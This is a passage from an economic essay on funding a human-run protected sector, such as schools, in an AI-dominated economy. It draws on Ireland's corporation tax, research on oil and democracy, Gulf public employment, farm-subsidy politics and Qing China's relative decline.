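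A payment worth 5% of GDP requires factors of only 3.3 and 1.9. The money could pay for public services instead. A service of fixed size takes up a smaller share of GDP as the economy grows, so the required capture would fall over time. Nayebi notes that governments such as Singapore's and Abu Dhabi's already get revenue from investments as well as taxes. The calculation leaves out any new jobs or tasks that AI creates and doesn't predict when AI will reach these levels.

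These proposals would give a protected sector different kinds of funding:

| Source of money | Does it keep pace with the AI-run sector? | Main danger for the protected budget |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | No, it follows total pay | Wages may fall |
| Consumption, including AI services sold to households | Only if owners spend their gains in the country | Reinvested and foreign income escapes |
| Rents | Yes, if rents grow with the sector | Governments may be unable to identify them |
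| Computing power or robots | Probably | Firms invest less or move abroad |
| Capital owned by AI systems | Yes, at a constant rate | The state may be unable to collect it |
| Public shareholdings | Yes, if the fund owns the right companies | Share prices may collapse |

New taxes could also arrive too late. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments have responded to past major economic changes, sometimes belatedly, with new taxes such as the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and value added tax later in the century. A few years' delay matters more when the economy changes quickly, because schools have to pay their staff in the meantime.

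### Ireland's corporation tax

Ireland already pays for a large part of its public spending by taxing the profits of a small group of multinational companies. In the first eleven months of 2025, it collected €29.4 billion in corporation tax and €33.7 billion in income tax (Government of Ireland, *Corporation tax strong to end November*). Corporation tax for the full year was almost €33 billion, 17% more than in 2024, according to Central Statistics Office figures reported in NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That is about 24% of the €137 billion in total tax given in The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026).

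Receipts have risen further since. The government collected a record €10.8 billion in November 2026, helped by strong technology earnings and a new top-up tax, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). The top-up, part of an international agreement, raises the rate to 15% for companies with revenues above €750 million. The finance minister, Simon Harris, expects it to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

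Ireland's experience partly answers the problem of foreign ownership. A government can fund schools and hospitals by taxing the profits that foreign-owned companies report in its country. But not every country could do this at once. Bastani and colleagues note that multinational companies shift profits to Ireland, which inflates the country's measured output. Some of Ireland's revenue therefore comes at the expense of the countries where the companies earned the money. A minimum tax rate in most countries would make shifting profits less worthwhile, which could help the countries that now lose revenue and eventually reduce Ireland's receipts.

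The revenue is also insecure. Without the receipts that the Department of Finance considers a windfall, the state would run an €11 billion deficit, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026). The timing of companies' payments can also affect the public accounts. McNally (2026) reports in *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* that multinationals brought payments forward in September 2026, which raised that month's receipts to €4.9 billion and led the department to lower its near-term forecast.

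The department had warned in December 2025 against basing permanent spending on this revenue, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Offshoring Risks to Corporate Tax Receipts* (2025). A guarantee of teachers' jobs is permanent spending, so the state would still owe the salaries if a few companies moved their profits elsewhere. Spending has nevertheless kept rising with tax receipts, according to The Irish Times' *Record €85bn tax take as Government spending continues to climb* (2026).

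Ireland has set up two funds, the Future Ireland Fund and the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund, to save some of the windfall for known future costs, according to IFSC.ie's *Fiscal performance broadly in line with expectations to end-November* (2023). A fund earning 4% a year after inflation could in principle pay for a protected service permanently, but it would need €25 billion for a service that cost €1 billion a year, or €50 billion if rising wages increased the service's real cost by 2% a year. With that 2% growth in costs, Ireland's entire corporation tax for 2025 would endow a service costing about €660 million in its first year.

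## Whether governments answer to whoever funds them

A government that taxed AI companies successfully could easily afford a protected school system, but it might have less reason to keep one. Political scientists have long argued that rulers listen to the people whose money they need. Most of the evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. It suggests that such revenue helps dictatorships survive, but the evidence that it undermines established democracies is much weaker.

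### From workers' taxes to AI profits

The argument has four steps:

1. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to earn well and pay willingly. In return, it offers things they want, such as schools, courts and a say in how it spends the money.
2. A government with enough money from another source needs less from its citizens, so it can offer them less.
3. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the companies that own them.
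4. The government will then have less reason to listen to workers, including those in a protected sector, because their work no longer pays its bills.

Political scientists developed the claims about outside revenue by studying oil states, while the claims about AI are forecasts.

The link between taxes and representation comes from the history of England and France. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) summarises research on how people demanded a say in government when the monarch tried to raise more tax. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) explains that taxpayers who can move their wealth out of reach have strong bargaining power.

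Kulveit and colleagues add that states have needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. They point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this argument to schools. They think the state will lose its incentive to pay for schools, even though parents will still want human teachers. Many people expect that preference to protect teaching from automation.

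Suppose a child's schooling costs the state £100,000 and raises that child's lifetime earnings by £400,000. If the state taxes those earnings at 37%, it gets back £148,000 and makes £48,000, ignoring interest. If AI lowers the gain in earnings to £100,000, the state gets back only £37,000 and loses £63,000 on the child's schooling, even if it is far richer overall than before.

Governments have always had reasons besides profit to fund schools, though. They also pay for the care of people with severe dementia, who will never work again, partly because voters want it. Voters might want schools for similar reasons.

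### How oil money can weaken accountability

Economists in the early twentieth century used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments outside Europe. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 study largely about Iran. He defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani, Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where the rents come from abroad and go directly to the government, and where only a few people take part in producing them.

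Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and several of their neighbours. Ross describes several ways such money could hold back democracy. One is that people who pay low taxes have less reason to ask what the government does with their money. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar, for example, became less accountable to the merchants after the discovery of oil. The reverse may have happened in Jordan, where pressure for political representation grew in the 1980s after foreign aid and money from Jordanians working abroad declined.

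The political scientist John Waterbury, however, found little evidence that taxation had led people in the Middle East to demand accountable government. Heavy taxes provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not campaign for democracy.

Governments can also spend oil money on patronage, meaning jobs, contracts and benefits that reward loyalty. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped keep one party in power. Several Middle Eastern governments went further in the same decade, destroying independent organisations and setting up others that served the state.

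Governments can also use oil revenue to fund repression. The Republic of Congo used its oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard. Ross found that countries with larger oil exports spent more on their armed forces relative to the size of their economies, but the evidence that this spending explained their lack of democracy was weak.

Farm exports did not have the same effect as oil. Farming employs many people, and most of the money goes to private producers before the government can take a share. An AI-run sector would employ few people, like oil, but its income would go to private companies first, as it does in farming.

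### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. His model predicts each country's score from conditions five years earlier, including its score, income and fuel exports as a share of GDP. In this model, a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s would lose about 1.5 points.

He also calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. The loss is smaller in richer countries:

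| Income per person before the discovery | Oil as a share of the enlarged economy | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 38% | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | 23% | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | 6% | −0.16 |

This fits the experience of Norway, Britain and the United States, where large oil discoveries did no visible damage to democracy. But the model gives this result because the same $10 billion is a much smaller share of a rich economy, as the middle column, calculated from Ross's figures, shows. The model doesn't assume that rich countries resist oil money any better. If an export industry tripled the size of an economy, Ross's estimates would imply a loss of about 1.3 points whether the country began rich or poor. That goes well beyond the model's data, but it means the table is little reassurance to a rich country about an AI-run sector that could come to dominate its economy.

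Part of the apparent effect of oil may come from regional history. When Ross allowed for differences between the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and the rest of the world, the estimated effect shrank by about 40%. He reported in a footnote that it was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for all fixed differences between countries.

In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. Oil countries might be undemocratic for reasons that predate oil, so the two researchers followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals, they found that democracy declined as dependence grew in eight, the opposite in 19 and nothing conclusive in the other 26. In an analysis of 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy.

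*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil became harmful only after the 1970s. For most of the two centuries, hardly any country produced much oil. As late as 1949, only four produced more than $100 worth per person, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments nationalised them or forced them to accept worse terms. One estimate puts governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

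From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with oil. Andersen and Ross therefore object to comparing oil countries only with their own past. Many did become more democratic, but they missed most of the wave of democratisation in other countries.

This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, but the effect is modest and depends on the date chosen for the change. If oil began to matter in 1980, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it began to matter in 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments captured oil profits, but acknowledge they can't prove it without better data on nationalisation.

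Prichard and colleagues tested the theory more directly. Most researchers had measured how much oil a country produced, although the theory is about government revenue. Using a new dataset that separates ordinary taxes from revenue such as oil income, they found that countries with more non-tax revenue were consistently less democratic. They found mixed evidence that higher taxes made countries more democratic.

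AI revenue may weaken a government's accountability more by giving it a large sum to spend on patronage or repression than by ending its need for citizens' taxes. If so, the rules for spending that revenue would matter at least as much as its source.

The strongest evidence that oil itself affects how democratic a government is may come from countries whose oil production has declined. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries after their production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among larger producers.

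### Institutions before the windfall

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and an active press. Its elected governments put much of the oil money into a public fund, which was worth more than $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote about it. Nayebi treats the fund as evidence that a capable state can turn an industry's concentrated profits into public property.

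Kuwait already had a ruling family when it found oil, and the family controlled the new revenue. The family then needed the merchants less, so the merchants lost some of their influence over it. In Norway, by contrast, voters could still remove a government that misused the oil money.

Comparing two countries can't establish that institutions made the difference. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected to its comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo because the two differ in too many other ways, and the same is true of Norway and Kuwait. Some broader studies find that oil makes both democracies and dictatorships last longer, while others find that it prolongs dictatorships and has little effect on democracies. Either way, a country that is already democratic when the money arrives is at less risk.

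Guyana is a recent test, since it held competitive elections before its oil boom began. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics. This is encouraging, but the boom is only a few years old, and Andersen and Ross found that oil's effects build up over time.

Oil may even have helped democracy in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning argues that this is because wealthy people in a very unequal country have less reason to fear majority rule if the government can fund itself from oil instead of taxing them. AI revenue might not reassure the wealthy in the same way, because many of the wealthiest people would own the AI companies the government wanted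 to tax.

Autocrats with oil money sometimes provide good public services. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

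Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks such cases when it says most citizens of countries like Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Oil money allowed these governments to neglect their people, but they still had reasons not to. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people for long once governments had AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

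### Government jobs in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies already have something like a protected workforce alongside an economy that other people run. In Kuwait, most citizens who have jobs work for the government, while foreigners, who can't vote, do most of the work in private companies. Oil revenue pays the citizens' salaries, so their jobs don't depend on what private companies earn or on how much their own work produces.

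These workers have had influence over their own pay. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced 60,000 new security jobs and a minimum wage for public employees. In 2016, after oil prices fell, it cut their allowances, then restored them the next year. Officials attributed the reversal to better public finances, though worry about discontent probably played a part.

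Government employees' influence over their pay has not given them much say in how their countries are run. Saudi employees could not vote the government out. Kuwaitis had an elected parliament that could obstruct ministers, and it was their main formal means of bargaining over government jobs. The emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years, though citizens kept their jobs.

Public jobs can also make people cautious about opposing the government. A teacher whose salary, housing and pension all come from the state risks more by opposing it than one who could find similar work elsewhere. Ross found that countries where the government spent a larger share of GDP on wages and purchases tended to become less democratic. But his measure includes many costs besides wages, and several European democracies have large public sectors. A big public payroll seems to be most useful to rulers who don't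 face elections.

Angering citizens who hold government jobs is also dangerous for Gulf governments, because these workers and their families make up much of the citizen population. Teachers in an AI-run economy might lack this advantage, since a protected sector that employed only a few percent of adults would be easier to ignore.

### Where AI revenue differs from oil

An AI company can report its profits in another country or build its next data centre there, whereas an oil field can't move. If taxpayers who can leave win the most concessions from the state, AI companies may gain much of the influence that workers lose. The government would then be less independent than an oil monarchy that owns its wells, because it would have to keep the companies content.

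Companies can also lobby. Suppose a few AI companies pay half of a country's taxes and want permission to sell automated lessons to its schools. The law might reserve teaching for people, but ministers would have to weigh teachers' objections against the risk of losing the revenue that funds their salaries. Data centres reduce this risk somewhat because companies can't easily move them.

None of the oil studies shows whether taxes on AI profits would work like oil revenue or like ordinary taxes. Ross counts taxes on company profits as ordinary taxes, which he found to be associated with more democracy. In Prichard and colleagues' data, an AI company's taxes would also count as ordinary taxes, since they don't come from natural resources. Beblawi's definition fits a government that owns an AI company and sells its services abroad better than one that taxes hundreds of private firms at home.

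Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Ireland gets about 24% of its tax from company profits, which is close to Norway's share from oil. Ireland remains a democracy, but its workers and consumers still pay most of the remaining tax.

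According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), American lawmakers have begun to discuss AI taxes in concrete terms, and Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund that would use technology companies' contributions to support workers and infrastructure. The paper recommends using AI taxes to pay for government oversight of AI. This would give regulators a steady income, but also a financial reason to avoid slowing the industry.

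*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to legislate before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense because workers still have the bargaining power to shape the law. But the tax would make the government dependent on AI output, which is the problem the tax is supposed to prevent. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would have the same drawback, since the government could fund itself from dividends without relying on taxpayers. Norway's experience suggests that this drawback is tolerable if voters control the fund.

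Oil also runs out, and the countries that Andersen and colleagues studied became more democratic as it did. A government that relies on AI revenue could not expect it to run out in the same way, so a mistake in setting up its institutions might be much harder to correct.

People keep their votes however little tax they pay, which is the best reason for optimism. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most years since 2011 British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. Because this guarantee keeps pace with wages, pensioners have done better than a sector protected in absolute terms. They are numerous and likely to vote, and most younger people expect to become pensioners themselves.

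Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections also depend on officials to count the votes and on soldiers and police officers to accept the result. Even the richest oil states still rely on people in these roles, so their history can't show what would happen if AI systems filled them instead.

As long as elections work, a small protected sector needs support from people outside it. Teachers and nurses are a minority of voters, so they will keep their budgets only if enough parents and patients support them. Farm lobbies have won generous subsidies, though farmers are an even smaller share of the workforce.

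## Agriculture: a falling share and rising political support

Farmers are a small minority in rich countries, but for much of the twentieth century governments protected them more as their numbers fell. Farming is therefore a well-documented case of a sector that lost most of its share of the economy but kept its influence over the policies that governed it. It is a poor guide to what would happen to a human-run sector's share of spending, because farming shrank for nearly the opposite reason.

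### How American farming shrank

Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, trace the decline from 1900, when agriculture employed 41% of American workers:

| Year | Agriculture's share of workers | Agriculture's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | – |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% |
| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 2000–02 | 1.9% | 0.7% |

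Pardey and Alston (2024) find that the transformation of US agriculture was largely complete by 1980. In 2023, farms contributed $222.3 billion to the economy, about 0.8% of GDP, according to *What is agriculture's share of the overall U.S. economy?* from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The American Farm Bureau Federation, a farm lobby, counts about 2.5 million farm jobs, less than 2% of the workforce.

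Farm output grew greatly over the century. The number of farms fell by 63%, but total farmland hardly changed, so the average farm became nearly three times as large.

Farming's share fell partly because people want only so much food, even as they get richer. American households spent 12.9% of their budgets on food in 2024, down from 13.3% in 2004, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*. Most of that money goes to food manufacturers, shops, restaurants and other businesses. Farms added 6.7 cents to each dollar spent on American-produced food in 2024, according to the same agency. Farms therefore contribute roughly 86 cents of every $100 a household spends.

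Productivity also grew faster in agriculture than in manufacturing. Dimitri and colleagues put annual growth from 1948 to 1999 at 1.9% in agriculture and 1.3% in manufacturing, enough to multiply productivity by about 2.6 and 1.9 over the whole period. Tractors replaced horses and mules, breeders developed better crops and animals, and fertilisers and pesticides became cheap.

When productivity grows much faster than demand, the need for workers falls quickly. If people want 1% more food each year and each farm worker produces 4% more, farms need about 3% fewer workers each year, and the workforce halves in about 24 years.

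### Shrinking under protection

Much of the decline in American farming's share of workers happened under government protection. From 1933, the government supported crop prices and limited how much farmers could grow. It lent farmers money against their harvest at a set price per bushel. If the market price stayed below that level, the farmer could keep the money and give the government the crop. These programmes were central to farm policy for decades, yet agriculture's share of workers fell from 21.5% in 1930 to 4% in 1970.

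South Korea protected its farmers far more heavily. Diao, Dyck and colleagues (2002), in *Structural Change and Agricultural Protection*, modelled the country's whole economy using data for 1975 and 1990. Agriculture's share of GDP fell between those years, even though the gap between Korean and world prices for protected products widened. When they removed the 1990 trade barriers in their model, agriculture's share dropped to its actual 1996 level, so protection had delayed the decline by about six years.

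Japan's rice tariff shows the limits of such protection, because it can exclude foreign competitors but can't make Japanese families eat more rice. Kazuhito Yamashita points out that the tariff is 341 yen per kilogram and Japanese rice sells for 250 yen, so foreign rice would cost more even if exporters gave it away.

### Farming was the fast-improving sector

In Baumol's terms, farming was a progressive sector. Its output became cheap and plentiful, and people spent the savings on other things. The AI-run sector is more likely to follow this path, as computers and lighting already have. A protected human-run sector, such as schools, would instead be the stagnant sector, whose share of spending rises if buyers find its output hard to replace.

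A human-run sector could still lose much of its share of spending if AI-made alternatives were good enough. Food as a whole never had a substitute of that kind, but work animals did. American farms had 21.6 million work animals in 1900. By 1960 they had 3 million horses and mules, and 4.7 million tractors. Horses are a better comparison than farmers for work that a machine can take over completely.

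Farm programmes also didn't reserve the work for people. A farmer could replace farmhands with a harvesting machine and still receive the guaranteed price. A law protecting human-run schools would have to forbid schools from replacing their staff with AI in the same way. It could prevent job losses like those in farming, but it would give up some of the kind of productivity growth that made food cheap.

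The political part of the agricultural precedent applies better to AI-driven growth. A group's ability to win protection depends on how many members it has, what the protection costs everyone else and who opposes it, regardless of why its sector shrank. These conditions would not all be the same for teachers as they were for farmers.

### The developmental paradox

Poor countries have tended to tax farmers, who make up a large part of their population, while rich countries have tended to subsidise their few farmers. Economists call this the developmental paradox because one might expect the larger group to get more from politicians.

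Much of the taxation of farmers is indirect. A government that taxes cocoa exports leaves growers with less than the world price. If it also puts tariffs on imported manufactured goods, farmers pay more for what they buy, and industry can outbid them for workers and capital.

Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, review the evidence using a World Bank database that covers 82 countries and 75 farm products between 1955 and 2010. For each product, it estimates the nominal rate of assistance, which is the percentage by which government policy raises farmers' gross returns above what a free market would give them. A negative rate means that policy lowers their returns. The relative rate of assistance then compares farming with other industries whose products can be traded:

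Relative rate = 100 × [(100 + farm rate) / (100 + non-farm rate) − 1]

If policy raises returns by 20% in farming and by 50% in manufacturing, the relative rate is −20%, which means policy favours manufacturers even though it also helps farmers.

The change was dramatic in parts of Asia:

| Relative rate of assistance to farming | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −13% | 42% | 126% | 180% | 148% |
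| Taiwan | −4% | 3% | 20% | 47% | 63% |
| China | – | – | −54% | −17% | 2% |
| India | −51% | −41% | −11% | −13% | 0% |

The paradox is a tendency with many exceptions. Income and farmland per person account for 59% of the variation in relative rates across all the countries and years studied, but the figure is 72% in Asia and 7% in Africa. Countries with little farmland per person tend to give more assistance, so the farmers least able to compete abroad often receive the most. Similarly, a human-run sector could keep its political support even if AI-run firms could do its work more cheaply.

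The paradox also complicates the claim that governments listen to whoever funds them, because a group can have considerable influence over the policies that affect it without being an important source of revenue. Farmers in rich countries often cost the treasury money and still obtain favourable policies. Farmers in many poor countries paid heavily through export taxes and low prices but had little power to stop it. Their payments may have given them little bargaining power because peasants could not move their land out of the tax collector's reach.

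### Why fewer farmers won more support

The simplest explanation is that a small group costs each person outside it less to support. Suppose a government gives every farmer $10,000 a year and charges all other workers equally. Each of those workers would pay about $6,900 if farmers were 41% of workers, as in the United States in 1900, but about $190 if farmers were 1.9%.

The same arithmetic explains why governments tax farmers when there are many of them. Taking $100 from each farmer would give every other worker about $69 if farmers were 41% of workers, but about $2 if they were 2%.

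Farmers also lose votes as their numbers fall, but Anderson and colleagues cite theoretical studies in which, under plausible assumptions, the weaker opposition outweighs this loss. They also report ample evidence, across countries and over time, that protection rises as economies become less agricultural.

This explanation applies well to a protected sector of fixed size. If the rest of the economy grew tenfold, the same schools would take a much smaller share of other people's incomes, unless the schools' costs rose nearly as fast. Voters might then tolerate the expense even if few of them worked in schools.

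#### Smaller food bills

Protection that raises food prices also hurts people less as they become richer. A family that spends 60% of its income on food loses the equivalent of 6% of its income when food prices rise by 10%. For a family that spends 12.9%, the loss is about 1.3%. Factory owners also have less reason to object, because expensive food puts less upward pressure on wages.

Human-run services might move in the opposite direction from agriculture. If the cost disease raised their share of household or public budgets, taxpayers and customers would have a stronger reason to resist paying their workers more. If good AI substitutes held that share down, protecting these services would cost less, but people would also miss them less if they disappeared.

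#### Easier organisation

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups struggle to act together because members benefit from a campaign whether or not they contribute. A campaign that won farmers $1 billion would bring each of them $100 if there were ten million farmers, but $1,000 if there were one million. Members of the smaller group have more reason to pay their dues and can more easily notice who doesn't. Better transport, communications and schooling also helped farmers to organise.

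A human-run sector with guaranteed jobs would not get this advantage from economic growth. Its share of all workers might fall, but the number of people who had to cooperate would stay the same. Teachers already have strong unions in many countries, so they may not need the advantage.

Olson's argument also applies to opponents. Higher food prices cost each of millions of consumers only a little, so few had reason to campaign against them. A law that reserved teaching for people could exclude a handful of AI companies from a large market. Those companies would be rich and easy to organise, so teachers might face much more determined opposition than farmers did.

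#### The politics of decline

Economic growth typically widens the gap between farm and city incomes, because industry and services grow faster and farmers can't easily put their land and equipment to other uses. Farmers then have more to gain from lobbying, and politicians can win their loyalty by narrowing the gap.

Decline can also make lobbying more profitable. In a growing industry that is easy to enter, a subsidy attracts new firms, which compete away the gains. A subsidy to a declining industry may still leave profits too low to attract newcomers, so the existing owners keep the benefit. Some economists also think governments respond more strongly to a group's losses than to another group's missed gains.

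An AI boom might not fit this pattern. If only a few companies can afford to build the best AI systems, new competitors will not quickly erode the benefits those companies get from favourable laws, so the companies could lobby as hard as any declining industry.

#### Rural votes

Farmers are spread out, which makes them hard to organise but can make them powerful in elections, because they vote in many districts. Electoral rules can add to that power. Each American state has two senators, so Wyoming has as many as California, whose population is more than 60 times as large. Rural votes also count for more if a country doesn't redraw its districts as people move to cities. Japan, for example, was slow to redraw its districts after the Second World War.

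The 1933 farm law also had electoral value because it helped secure rural and southern support for Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Teachers and nurses would gain little from rules that favour the countryside, because they live wherever their pupils and patients do. But every district would have some of them among its voters.

It is hard to say how much each of these explanations contributes, because the changes happen at about the same time. As countries become richer, their farmers become fewer and better organised, food takes up less of people's budgets, and farm incomes often fall behind other incomes. The pattern of rising protection is therefore better established than its causes.

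### Support since the 1980s

The paradox has weakened since the 1980s. Many poor countries have reduced taxes on farmers, and many rich countries have reduced farm protection. In the European Union, the relative rate of assistance fell from an average of 77% in the 1980s to 11% in 2005–10. These figures exaggerate the change because they leave out payments that don't depend on what farmers currently produce, and because high world food prices in the later years narrowed the gap with European prices.

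The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures support as a share of farmers' gross receipts. If a policy doubles the price of a crop, support is 50% by this measure and 100% by the World Bank's. Support in OECD countries averaged 28% of receipts in 2000–02 and 13% in 2022–24, according to the OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025).

Support varies widely between countries. In 2022–24 it was between 40% and 49% of farm receipts in Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and South Korea, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2025*. Policy still reduced farmers' receipts by 11% to 15% in Argentina, Vietnam and India. China's support rose from 5% in 2000–02 to 13% in 2022–24. The farm news report *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* gives OECD figures of 32% for Japan, 7% for the United States and 2.7% for Australia.

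Small farm sectors in rich countries do not always win subsidies. In Australia and New Zealand, tariffs favoured manufacturers and put farmers at a disadvantage for most of the twentieth century. Governments there have since cut assistance to both farming and manufacturing nearly to zero.

Worldwide, farm support has followed much the same path as a sector protected in absolute terms. The OECD estimates that 54 countries provided $842 billion a year in 2022–24, including help for consumers and shared services such as research. Annual support since 2020 has been about a fifth higher in cash terms than in the decade before the pandemic, but total support fell from 1.1% of GDP in 2000–02 to 0.89% in 2022–24.

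Support for agriculture exceeded $950 billion in 2025, nearly 15% more than in 2023, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026). Since 2023 it has grown faster than farm production, partly reversing the pattern of earlier decades. In OECD countries, most of the increase came from direct payments to farmers, including emergency aid after disasters. This suggests that a small sector can still get help quickly when it is in trouble.

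### What farmers' influence bought

Farmers used their influence mainly to secure income and keep out competition, but they also affected trade policy far beyond their own industry. Agricultural policies, including those on trade, caused an estimated 70% of the global economic cost of distortions to trade in goods in 2004, although farming made up only 3% of world GDP. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the EU seemed willing to let a round of world trade talks collapse over farm policy.

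The power to obstruct a trade agreement gives farmers influence over the wider economy. Farm protection also cost South Korea some of its GDP, and that cost did not fall between 1975 and 1990 even though agriculture's share did. But farmers did not gain control over what other industries produced, and they could not stop workers and investment from moving to the cities. The EU's farm policy took 40% of the EU budget in 2013, but that budget is only about 1% of the members' combined income.

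American farm households once earned less than the national average, but in 2002 they earned nearly $8,000 more. Subsidies were only part of the reason. By then, 93% of farm households had income from outside the farm, up from 54% in 1970, and Dimitri and colleagues say off-farm work played a key role in raising farm households' income.

Much of the support did not go to typical farmers. When a government raises the price of wheat, a farm that sells ten times as much wheat gains about ten times as much. Cotton accounted for 2% of the value of American farm production between 2002 and 2005 but 22% of government payments. England recently introduced a £100,000 cap on individual agreements under its main farm payment scheme to make payments less concentrated, according to FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026).

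Landowners can capture support even if they don't farm. If the government pays $100 for each cultivated acre, tenants can afford to offer up to $100 more per acre in rent, and competition for a fixed amount of land will push rents towards that limit. Suppliers also gain from subsidies for inputs such as fertiliser. The OECD estimates that only 25% of the money spent on these subsidies becomes extra income for farmers.

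American farm support also changed form as the sector shrank. In 1965, Congress combined lower price supports with direct payments to farmers. A 1996 law ended limits on production and introduced payments that did not depend directly on what farmers were growing. Farmers kept their public funding through each change, but none of these programmes guaranteed a set number of farm jobs.

A budget guarantee for schools could fail in the same way. If the law protected the money but did not require human teachers, schools could spend more on software and buildings and employ fewer people. Guaranteeing staff numbers would prevent that, but it would also make schools more expensive to run and give future governments a more obvious way to save money.

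## Qing China and the British landed aristocracy

Farmers in rich democracies kept collecting subsidies after they became a tiny part of the economy. Two nineteenth-century cases ended in larger losses. Qing China (1644–1912) had the world's biggest economy when much smaller industrial countries forced it to give up control of its tariffs and exempt foreigners from its courts. Britain's landed aristocracy stayed rich and governed the first industrial nation for decades, but it lost the tariff that supported its rents and, much later, its veto over new laws.

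### China's falling share

Historians call the widening gap in income between western Europe and Asia the Great Divergence. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimated China's output per head from records of farmland, harvests, crafts and government, and compared it with similar estimates for other countries. Their figures are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries:

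| Year | China | Japan | Britain | China as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1,089 | 676 | 1,563 | 70% |
| 1750 | 749 | – | 1,710 | 44% |
| 1800 | 654 | 828 | 2,080 | 31% |
| 1850 | 600 | 904 | 2,997 | 20% |

Qing China's total output rose by 0.36% a year between 1690 and 1840, or about 70% in all. But the population grew roughly twice as fast, and farmland and harvests did not keep up, so output per head fell by about 40%.

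Maddison, in *Chinese Economic Performance in the Long Run* (1998), estimated that China's average income held steady between 1700 and 1820 while its population rose from 138 million to 381 million. This would mean that the Chinese economy grew 0.85% a year, compared with 0.68% for Europe's. Broadberry and colleagues regard Maddison's early figures as "controlled conjectures" and find that living standards fell steadily instead. The economy kept growing in both sets of estimates.

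Stasis better describes the years from 1840 to 1912, though only on average. Ma and de Jong (2016), in *Unfolding the Turbulent Century*, find that China's output per head grew by 0.02% a year over that period, rising to a peak in the 1880s and then falling back. Output from mechanised factories grew by 8.7% a year between 1885 and 1920, but these factories accounted for only about 6% of industrial production in the 1880s, and traditional crafts were shrinking.

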